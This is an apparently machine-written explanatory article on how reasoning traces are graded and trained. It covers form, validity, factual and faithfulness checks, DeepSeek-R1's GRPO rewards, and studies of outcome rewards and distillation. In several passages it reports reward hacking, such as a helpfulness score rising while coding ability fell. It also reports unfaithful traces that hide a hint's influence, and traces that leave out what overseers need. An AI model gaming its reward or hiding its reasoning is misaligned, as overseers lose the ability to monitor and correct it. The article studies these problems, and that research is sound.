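# Grading the form and the correctness of AI reasoning traces

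## What a reasoning trace is and what can be graded in it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers score traces and answers to train models and to find out how good they are. The scores come from graders, which can be programs, models or people. Some graders compare only the final answer with a key. Others check the layout of the trace, whether each step follows, or whether the facts in it are true. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and training tends to improve whichever one the grader rewards.

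### Why models write traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can do only a limited amount of computing per token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the reasoning trace to a scratchpad. The model writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step, so the calculation can go further than a single step would allow. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains this in theoretical terms. One pass through a standard network has a fixed depth, so the network cannot add steps to that pass when a problem is hard. Writing tokens removes that limit, because an idealised network that may write t(n) tokens about an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, t(n) steps.

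*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two models' replies to a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and then defends the choice line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model first considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. In its trace, the model writes that the pencil and the candle fit well because height and drowning have little to do with how people make them, which is a reason against both. Someone who checked only the answer would miss this error.

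### The trace and the written solution

The sugar-cube reply contains an explanation but no trace, since the explanation came after the answer and cannot have helped to find it. The explanation is a written solution, meaning the explanation or proof that a model presents to its reader. Reasoning models usually produce both a trace and a written solution, as the same kind of text separated only by markers. The blog post *what is reasoning* describes the markers in gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. One marker opens an "analysis" channel for the trace, another opens a "final" channel for the answer, and ordinary software uses the markers to sort the text. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, developers should drop the analysis text from later turns of the conversation once the model has produced its final message.

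OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users of the company's hosted models see only a summary of the reasoning. A good grade for the trace, the summary or the written solution does not carry over to the other two, because a clean solution can follow a trace full of mistakes. The trace is also an incomplete record of the model's computation. Hashim relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does somewhat more of its work between written notes than earlier models did. The company's chief scientist replied that the depth of each step is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

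### How models learn to write traces

One way to train a model to write reasoning traces is by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on chosen examples, here problems with traces and answers, so that it becomes more likely to write text like them. If a stronger model wrote the examples, the method is called distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the model in training as the student. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. The procedure doesn't check whether a trace is correct, so the quality of what the model learns to imitate depends on which examples the developer chooses.

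The other way is reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits reasoning because a program can often do the scoring. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution and running a plan for a computer network in a simulator. Developers now train all major general-purpose models this way, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this training teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

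Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out the mathematics. At time t the state s_t consists of the prompt x and the tokens so far, and the action a_t is the next token. A reward function r gives each action a number, and training looks for the model that maximises the expected total over a response of at most H tokens:

J = E[ r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

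An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. It sets r to zero at every token except the last, where r equals R(x, y), the score of the complete response y, so J reduces to E[R(x, y)]. Training then has no information about which part of a long trace earned the score. A step-level reward assigns a score at the end of each reasoning step and adds the scores up. This gives training more information, but a person or an automated grader has to judge the steps.

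### One question, four traces

Suppose someone asks a model, "An adult takes two 500 mg paracetamol tablets three times a day. Does that stay under the usual daily maximum?" The question doesn't give the maximum, so the model has to supply it. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* allows one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and up to eight tablets in 24 hours, which comes to 4,000 mg. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Acetaminophen* (the American name for paracetamol) states that figure directly for everyone aged 12 and over. Six tablets contain 3,000 mg, so the answer is yes. The word "usual" matters because the NHS adds that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose.

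Here are four invented traces, all of which end in "yes":

- Tidy and valid: "Each dose is 2 × 500 = 1,000 mg. Three doses make 3,000 mg. The usual adult maximum is 4,000 mg in 24 hours. 3,000 is less than 4,000, so yes."
- Untidy and valid: "max 4,000 so thats 8 tablets. 2 and 2 and 2 is 6. 6 less than 8. or in mg, 6 × 500, 3,000, under 4,000, same thing. yes"
- Wrong sum: "Each dose is 2 × 500 = 1,000 mg. Three doses make 3,500 mg. The usual adult maximum is 4,000 mg in 24 hours. 3,500 is less than 4,000, so yes."
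- Wrong maximum: "Each dose is 2 × 500 = 1,000 mg. Three doses make 3,000 mg. The usual adult maximum is 5,000 mg in 24 hours. 3,000 is less than 5,000, so yes."

An answer check compares the last word with the answer key and passes all four traces. If the model also produced attempts that ended in "no", an outcome reward would give these four the same credit, despite the wrong sum and the wrong maximum among them. Guessing is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, but the problem also occurs on other kinds. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark on which as many as 51.8% of right answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems had invalid traces. Nwadike and colleagues add that a model may recall a right answer from memory if the training data included the test question or a similar one.

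Form is everything about a trace except whether it is right: its layout (such as tags and sections), its structure (how steps follow, branch and return), and its style. A grader that requires full sentences in a fixed order rejects the untidy trace, which contains no errors, and passes the two that contain some. Grading form is still popular with developers because a few lines of code can check much of it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained partly with a format reward, which rewards layout such as putting the reasoning between the required tags. Its training also scored each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question.

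A trace is valid if every step, including the answer, follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Nwadike and colleagues want validity checked mechanically wherever possible, by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker, or replaying the model's tool calls. A calculator, for example, is enough to catch the error in a trace that adds three doses of 1,000 mg and gets 3,500 mg. Where no mechanical check exists, a person or a model has to grade the trace. One option is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step but can score a fluently written error as correct. Nwadike and colleagues treat judgments made against a written rubric as weaker evidence, which seems right because the judge may respond to how plausible a step sounds.

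A validity check doesn't catch the wrong maximum. The question doesn't imply any figure for the maximum, so the grader can only accept 5,000 mg as a premise and check whether the trace reasons correctly from it, which it does. To catch the error, a grader needs a source outside the trace. That source lets the grader check factual accuracy, which is whether the trace's claims about the world are true, regardless of the logic connecting them. The error does no harm here, but if the model were asked about three tablets three times a day, which is 4,500 mg, the same false maximum would lead to a "yes" that could hurt someone.

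| Trace | Answer check | Form check | Validity check | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and valid | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Untidy and valid | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Wrong sum (3,500 mg) | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Wrong maximum (5,000 mg) | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

The table's last two columns can overlap in practice. A fact-checker who looks up only the medical claims will pass the wrong sum, but a stricter one could count 3,500 mg as a factual error too. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example "Albert Einstein died in 1965", which can fail on either count. It contradicts the prompt if the prompt gives the year as 1955, and it is a bad inference if earlier steps say only that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

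Published rubrics also define these criteria differently. Lee and Hockenmaier's "groundedness" means truth according to the prompt, including any documents in it, so a groundedness check would catch the 5,000 only if someone had pasted in the leaflet. The 1-to-5 factuality scale in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) covers both true facts and agreement with the problem. Another common criterion, utility, is whether a step helps to reach the right answer. Some graders estimate it by how often attempts that continue from that step succeed. On the paracetamol question, the false step "the maximum is 5,000 mg" would score very well on utility.

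### Faithfulness

None of these checks shows that the trace influenced the answer. Suppose the person asking adds, "My sister says it's fine." The model might go straight from that remark to "yes" and still write the same tidy trace, which would pass every column of the table. Such a trace is valid but not faithful, because it doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful traces by whether the prompt influences the answer through the trace or by a shortcut around it. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many papers instead use "faithful" for text that agrees with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity.

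Researchers have to intervene to detect the shortcut, because even a careful reading of the trace won't reveal it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard experiments: asking for the answer without the reasoning, planting a mistake in the trace, rewording the trace while keeping its meaning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. For the paracetamol question, a tester could change "3,000 mg" to "6,000 mg" in the tidy trace and let the model continue from there. A model that relies on its trace should now answer no. If it still answers yes, the answer probably didn't depend on the trace. However, a model that notices and corrects the planted error will also answer yes, so the tester has to check what it wrote after the change.

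*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this literature and reports mixed findings. Models frequently follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and they often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. But traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the problem right, so faithfulness is less likely on a calculation as easy as six times 500. Nwadike and colleagues cite critics who say that many tests count a trace as faithful only if it mentions every influence on the answer, and that other criteria give substantially higher faithfulness figures. They think researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it, rather than give up on traces because it is imperfect.

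A related property, monitorability, is how well an overseer can tell from a trace what a model is doing or about to do. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their traces left out key factors.

### Grading to evaluate and grading to train

All of these graders can serve more than one purpose. In evaluation, the grader scores what a model writes without changing the model. A developer can also have the model write many attempts and show the user only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model either, but the grader's errors matter more, because an attempt can rank first because the grader overrates it. In training, the developer uses the scores to update the model.

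An evaluator scores the text a model writes, whereas training pushes the model toward text that scores well. Pan and colleagues explain that training eventually leads the model to write text unlike anything in a learned grader's own training data, so the grader's scores for it are extrapolations. If the grader overrates some of that text, training makes it more common, and the score rises without any improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

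Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without getting better at the task the score was meant to measure. Grading form encourages this in the paracetamol case, because writing neat sentences is easier to learn than giving correct doses. Grading traces carries a further risk that grading answers does not, because a model trained to write acceptable traces may leave out what an overseer most needs to read. For this reason, some developers try not to grade traces at all during training.

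## DeepSeek-R1: rewarding the answer and the layout, not the steps

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Its training rewarded the final answer and the layout of the text, and almost never the reasoning itself. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the training method, and a longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds side experiments and failed attempts. The researchers had practical reasons for not grading the steps: they suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would hold the model back, and they had seen models exploit learned graders.

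Many developers have since built on R1's training method. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes an outside researcher who calls R1 "quite influential", and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes R1's scoring method as the dominant one for training on checkable answers.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from V3 Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Guo and colleagues set no other rules for the text because they wanted to see what training would produce without them.

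Programs did all the scoring. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could find it and compare it with the correct answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. These checks determined the accuracy reward. The model also received an equally weighted format reward for using the required tags, but neither reward depended on the reasoning it wrote between them.

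Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The traces also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to reflect on its work. But counting words measures only form, because a model can write "wait" and then correct nothing. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the longer traces helped, but it doesn't measure how many of their steps were valid.

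### Scoring attempts against each other

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization, usually shortened to GRPO ("policy" is the technical term for the model in training). An older method trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward from a half-finished attempt. That prediction is hard when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO drops the second model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If G attempts earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is its distance from the average, in standard deviations:

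A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Let ρ_i be the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the group's average of

min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D

The clip function removes the incentive to change an attempt's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. A_i applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a bad step in a successful attempt as much as a good one.

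Suppose the answer and the layout are worth one point each, and the model makes four attempts with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4), or about 0.71. The attempt that earned 2 points therefore has an advantage of 1/0.71, or about 1.41.

| Attempt | Answer | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
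| Wrong, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, without tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

A wrong answer with the tags earns the same reward as a right answer without them. On a question too hard for the model, only the layout affects the reward. If all four attempts are wrong and two have the tags, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the model learns only to write the tags. This matters mostly early in training, because once every attempt has the tags, the format point raises all the rewards equally and subtracting the average removes it.

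The method's other weakness, that it ignores errors in the steps, doesn't go away. In the paracetamol example, the traces with the 3,500 mg sum and the 5,000 mg maximum get the same credit as the two without errors. If all four have the right tags and the model also makes four correctly tagged attempts that end in "no", every "yes" attempt gets an advantage of 1 and every "no" attempt gets −1. If all eight attempts ended in "yes", their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the question.

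### Making the traces readable

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some of them mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of the base model's training data. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this. The AIME score after each stage gives a rough idea of how much making the traces readable reduced accuracy.

DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand traces in a conversational style. The resulting model was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions about form, but it scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attributed the drop to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy, format and language raised the score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then had the model write many new solutions and kept only those with right answers. It also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of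 code, so it was selecting for form as well as correctness. Fine-tuning on about 600,000 of these solutions and 200,000 other examples raised the score to 78.1%. A last round of reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%, so training for readability did not leave the final model below R1-Zero on AIME.

The language reward is the share of the trace's words that are in the target language:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

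DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. If the answer and the tags are worth a point each, an attempt can earn two points for form and one for being right. DeepSeek tested the reward by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics, but slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek kept the reward despite this because people prefer traces they can read.

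The last stage added learned graders for requests, such as writing tasks, where no program can check the answer. The helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning. The safety grader scored the trace as well, but for harmful content, not validity. R1's developers used these graders only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives another reason to add learned graders late, which is that early reasoning skills are fragile and it is safer to establish them with rules first.

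### Why DeepSeek did not grade the steps

DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step, and gave up on them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems. It is hard to define where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, since models may label steps badly and people can't label enough of them. Finally, models learn to exploit a learned grader, so developers have to keep retraining it, which takes computing power and complicates the rest of training. Pan and colleagues describe how a learned grader's score can change a lot when only the wording changes, which makes the grader easier to exploit.

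These objections come from experience, not a published comparison, and they apply mainly to learned graders used in training. DeepSeek found that a process reward model was good at ranking several finished attempts, where the model being graded cannot adapt to the grader. The objections also do not establish whether rewarding answers alone produces valid steps.

### What later recipes changed

Much of the later work on the recipe concerns its efficiency and stability. *Escaping the Verifier* names DAPO and GSPO as variants of GRPO that improved both. Other changes affect what the model is rewarded for.

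*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps one point for the answer and one for the format, so a tidy wrong answer still scores the same as an untidy right one. The format point now also requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, which stops the model from writing only a word or two before it answers. This test is crude, because "Six tablets make 3,000 mg, under 4,000, so yes" is valid but too short, while 100 characters of padding would pass. Still, the format reward as a whole seems to help small models. Without it, Wu and colleagues saw models skip reasoning, repeat themselves and add irrelevant text, especially in languages with little training data, such as Thai and Swahili. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was particularly prone to this.

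Their recipe also encourages the model to reason in different languages, whereas DeepSeek's language reward favors a single one. For each question, the model makes one attempt in any language it likes and four in languages chosen at random. Average accuracy on four English tests rose from 63.9% to 70.6%, compared with 66.8% for ordinary GRPO with English attempts only. This gain fits DeepSeek's finding that enforcing a single language slightly lowers performance. Before training, the model answered Thai questions in Chinese or Thai when it could choose, but by the third pass through the data it used English 99.7% of the time, although no reward mentioned English. Rewards for answers and layout can thus unintentionally change other features of the trace, such as its language, and a Thai reader may no longer be able to follow it.

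*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) breaks the tie by making form worth less than accuracy. A right answer earns 1.0. A closing tag after the reasoning earns 0.375, and so does having some text after it, for a maximum format bonus of 0.75. Before penalties, a wrong answer with perfect layout therefore earns less than a right answer with no format bonus. Missing or unclosed tags lose 0.3, and there are also penalties for failures that a simple tag check would miss: 0.6 for an empty reasoning section, 0.5 for repetition, and 0.75 for inventing the user's next message.

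Capping the bonus guarantees that right answers score higher than wrong ones only if the penalties are also small enough. A right answer in a text that never closes its reasoning section loses the bonus for the closing tag and incurs the 0.3 penalty. If the program also finds no text after the reasoning, because the reasoning never formally ended, the total is 0.7, just below the 0.75 for a well-formatted wrong answer.

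Kazakov and Javat also leave out the division by the standard deviation. That division enlarges small differences. If three of four attempts earn 2 and the fourth earns 1 because it lacks tags, the standard deviation is only 0.43. Dividing by it gives the untidy attempt an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than the −1.41 for a wrong and untidy attempt in the table above. Without the division, the advantage is −0.75.

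### What outcome rewards do to the trace

None of these recipes checks the quality of the reasoning. Their developers assume that rewarding a model for right answers will teach it to reason well, because good reasoning leads to right answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested part of this assumption by examining whether the model's answer depends on its trace and whether someone else could reach the answer from the trace.

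Their measure of dependence, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), comes from cutting the trace short. The model receives question q, writes a trace of T tokens and gives answer y. The tester then keeps only the first k tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records p_k, the probability that it gives y. With the whole trace the probability is p_T. The score averages the difference over all possible cuts:

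CIR = (1/T) × [ JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T) ]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution gives the chances of answering y and of answering anything else. In bits, JS is 0 when the two probabilities of y are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If a model has no chance of giving its eventual answer until halfway through the trace and is certain of it from then on, its CIR is 0.5. If it is certain from the start, its CIR is 0, however good the trace looks. CIR penalizes models that check their work. If a model finds the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest confirming it, it can score at most about 0.1, even if it needed that first tenth.

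The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses a second model as a reader. The tester deletes the answer from the trace, which leaves t′, and asks the reader for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if reader(q, t′) = reader(t′), and 0 otherwise

A high average means the trace already contains everything the question would add. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can pass with steps missing. It can also pass with wrong steps. A reader of the 3,500 mg trace would probably say "yes" with or without the question.

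Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can mark. They favoured tasks that the model sometimes got right and tasks with more than two possible answers. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had no earlier training of this kind. Outcome training made it more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace short hardly changed the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where accuracy improved by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks.

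On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations, then calculated where the lines met, so a reader could follow the reasoning to the answer. But on problems that asked it to rotate, mirror and crop a grid of numbers, its answers improved while its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate grids.

The likely explanation is that the model didn't need the trace for some tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained it again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version without a trace did about as well as the version with one, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the version with a trace was 18 points ahead. An outcome reward doesn't encourage a model to write a useful trace for tasks it can do without one.

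A higher score on answers is therefore poor evidence that the trace explains them. This doesn't mean that the traces contained false steps, since neither measure checks validity. Tasks with low causal importance or sufficiency before training tended to have low values afterwards.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried a little supervised training before the reinforcement learning. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, they had o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, write traces as if it were teaching a student. The smaller model learned to imitate the traces without seeing the final answers, then went through the usual outcome training.

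| Example traces | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy improved too, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The imitation stage changed what the model wrote at the start of reinforcement learning, so the outcome reward had more useful traces to reinforce. DeepSeek likewise fine-tuned R1 on a few thousand examples before reinforcement learning, although the stated purpose was readability.

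The other remedy needs no teacher. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

r = r_outcome + α × SR, or r = r_outcome + β × CIR

To save compute, Yu and colleagues calculated CIR at only ten points in the trace. Weights of 1.0 worked best, raising both measures while keeping accuracy at the level of ordinary outcome training. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other. The obvious way to cheat is to copy the question into the trace, so that a reader no longer needs the original. They therefore also scored the traces with a stricter version of sufficiency that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. The added reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model had started near zero.

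With a weight of 1.0, though, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns 1 point, the same as a right answer with an insufficient one. The format reward has the same problem. Sufficiency is harder to achieve than correct tags, but a model can still earn the point by arguing clearly for a false conclusion. This remedy also requires grading the trace during training, which some developers avoid in order to keep traces monitorable.

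### The argument that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They start from a puzzling result about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right answer. Models trained on outcomes do better than their base models when K is 1, but the base models often catch up or overtake them when K is large. Some researchers concluded that the training adds no new ability and only makes the model find its existing solutions sooner.

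Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K rewards luck, since a model that makes a thousand attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and the chain of thought is logically accurate and complete. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after outcome training. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the traces, and Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, the trained model beat its base at every K up to 1,024. When they repeated the training themselves, correct reasoning began to increase early and carried over to new questions.

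They also offer a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of attempts with a correct trace, α the chance of a right answer given a correct trace, and β the chance given an incorrect one. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β, and σ is the standard deviation. In a large group, the expected advantages are

correct trace: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect trace: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, correct traces have a positive expected advantage and incorrect ones a negative one. For example, suppose 40% of traces are correct, and 90% of correct traces and 30% of incorrect ones lead to right answers. Then μ is 0.54, σ is about 0.50, and the expected advantages are about 0.72 and −0.48. Training therefore makes correct traces more common, even though the reward doesn't evaluate the trace.

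The theorem holds under its assumptions, but it is about averages, and a particular shortcut can succeed more often than the average incorrect trace. Suppose one kind of faulty reasoning leads to the right answer 80% of the time, while other kinds rarely do. In the example above, the expected advantage of this shortcut is (0.80 − 0.54)/0.50, or about 0.52, so training will make it more common too.

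The gap between α and β also helps to explain the Stanford results. When a model can answer from the question alone, its answer is about as likely to be right after a bad trace as after a good one. The gap is then close to zero, so training puts little pressure on the model to write correct traces. Yu and colleagues found many such tasks, often small puzzles that a model can learn to solve directly, such as counting bits or rotating a grid. On the harder mathematics that Wen and colleagues used, a model is less likely to reach the right answer without working through the steps.

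Model size may also matter, since Wen and colleagues studied a model more than ten times as large. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME and repeated themselves as their traces grew longer. Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek later trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to 22.3% on the same test, compared with 7.9% for the standard version.

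Wen and colleagues measured whether a trace is correct, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the model uses it and whether a reader can recover the answer from it. A model that settles on its answer and then writes a flawless trace could do well on CoT-Pass@K and badly on causal importance. The correctness result also depends on the 8-billion-parameter judge, which, unlike a program that checks each step, may give some credit for a thorough style.

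They agree on one practical point. Wen and colleagues accept that the link between correct traces and right answers may be too weak in a base model at first, and that developers often need to fine-tune the model on good reasoning before they reward outcomes.

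## The Berkeley distillation experiment: what students copy from a teacher's traces

DeepSeek and the Stanford group both fine-tuned models on example traces before they rewarded answers. A student trained this way may learn valid reasoning or only the look of it. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), working mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to find out which parts of a trace a student needs. They damaged a teacher's traces in several ways, trained the same student on each damaged set, and compared the results.

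### Training on damaged traces

The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary Alibaba model of the same size. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 4,618 QwQ traces that reached the right answers to mathematics problems. They then tested it on MATH500, OlympiadBench, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, another American school competition.

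In some training sets, the researchers damaged the content of the traces. One set had the same number of traces, but all with wrong answers. In another, they replaced the real digits with random ones, which can produce statements like "1+1=3". In a third, they removed reasoning keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively", which GPT-4o-mini had found for them.

The remaining changes damaged the structure of the traces. A language model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, included a check or changed direction. Li and colleagues then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. They did not change the written solution that followed the trace.

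| Training traces | Average score (%) | AIME problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2 | 5 |
| Intact, right answers | 66.3 | 12 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 9 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 9 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | 0 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 | 10 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 7 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 4 |
| All steps replaced with foreign ones | 44.5 | 3 |

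The paper's table lists the untrained student's average as 56.7, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, which matches the paper's text. Using 56.7 would make training on shuffled traces look worse than no training.

Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure is critical to learning and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Damaging the structure does lower scores more than altering the content, but traces with no real digits left are a clear exception.

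Some of the smaller differences may be noise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points on the four-test average, so a difference of three AIME problems would account for most of the gap between right-answer and wrong-answer traces. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from the random seed alone, with AIME and AMC among the most variable tests. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that a distilled 70-billion-parameter model scored anywhere from 30% to 70% on the 2025 AIME.

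The Berkeley results contain a sign of this too. Removing 20% of the keywords gave an average of 62.3%, while removing half gave 65.9%. Removing fewer keywords shouldn't lower the score more, so gaps of three or four points mean little here. The drops from structural damage are larger, and they grew steadily as the share of damaged steps rose from a third to two thirds to all.

### Wrong content can still teach

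The digit experiment shows that a student can tolerate a lot of noise, but not that content doesn't matter. If a program replaces 70% of digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit appears 37% of the time (30% left unchanged and 7% restored by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that sees enough examples can still learn that the right digit is the most likely. When the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely, and the student learns to write numbers unrelated to the problem. This probably explains why the average falls from 62.0% to 2.7%, far below the untrained student's score.

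*Shape of Thought* (2025) offers two explanations for why students improve when trained on traces with wrong answers. One is that these traces still contain a good deal of correct content, since a single slip can spoil the answer and leave most of the steps sound. The other is that a model's text is closer than a person's to what the student would write.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, repeated the wrong-answer experiment on a larger scale. They had a teacher attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several students, training on the wrong-answer traces gave 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of training on the right-answer traces.

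They also tested students on the same problems they had trained on. A 4-billion-parameter student solved about 13% of these before training, 36.4% after training on right-answer traces, and 34.6% after training on wrong-answer traces. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. This is good evidence that a distillation set doesn't need all its answers to be right, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence on whether the steps need to be valid, because the filter checked only the final answer.

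### What shuffling breaks

Shuffling changes the structure of a trace, but it also makes the trace invalid. In the paracetamol example, it could put "3,000 is less than 4,000, so yes" before "Three doses make 3,000 mg", so the conclusion would use a number that hasn't been calculated yet. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a strange layout from the effect of broken logic. Li and colleagues blame the loss of logical consistency between steps, which is closer to validity than to form.

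A model writing a trace needs the intermediate results before it can work out the conclusion. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses this to protect a teacher model from being copied. It rewrites the teacher's traces so that each partial conclusion comes before its working. People can follow the rewritten traces easily, but a student model that imitates them has to state each conclusion before working it out.

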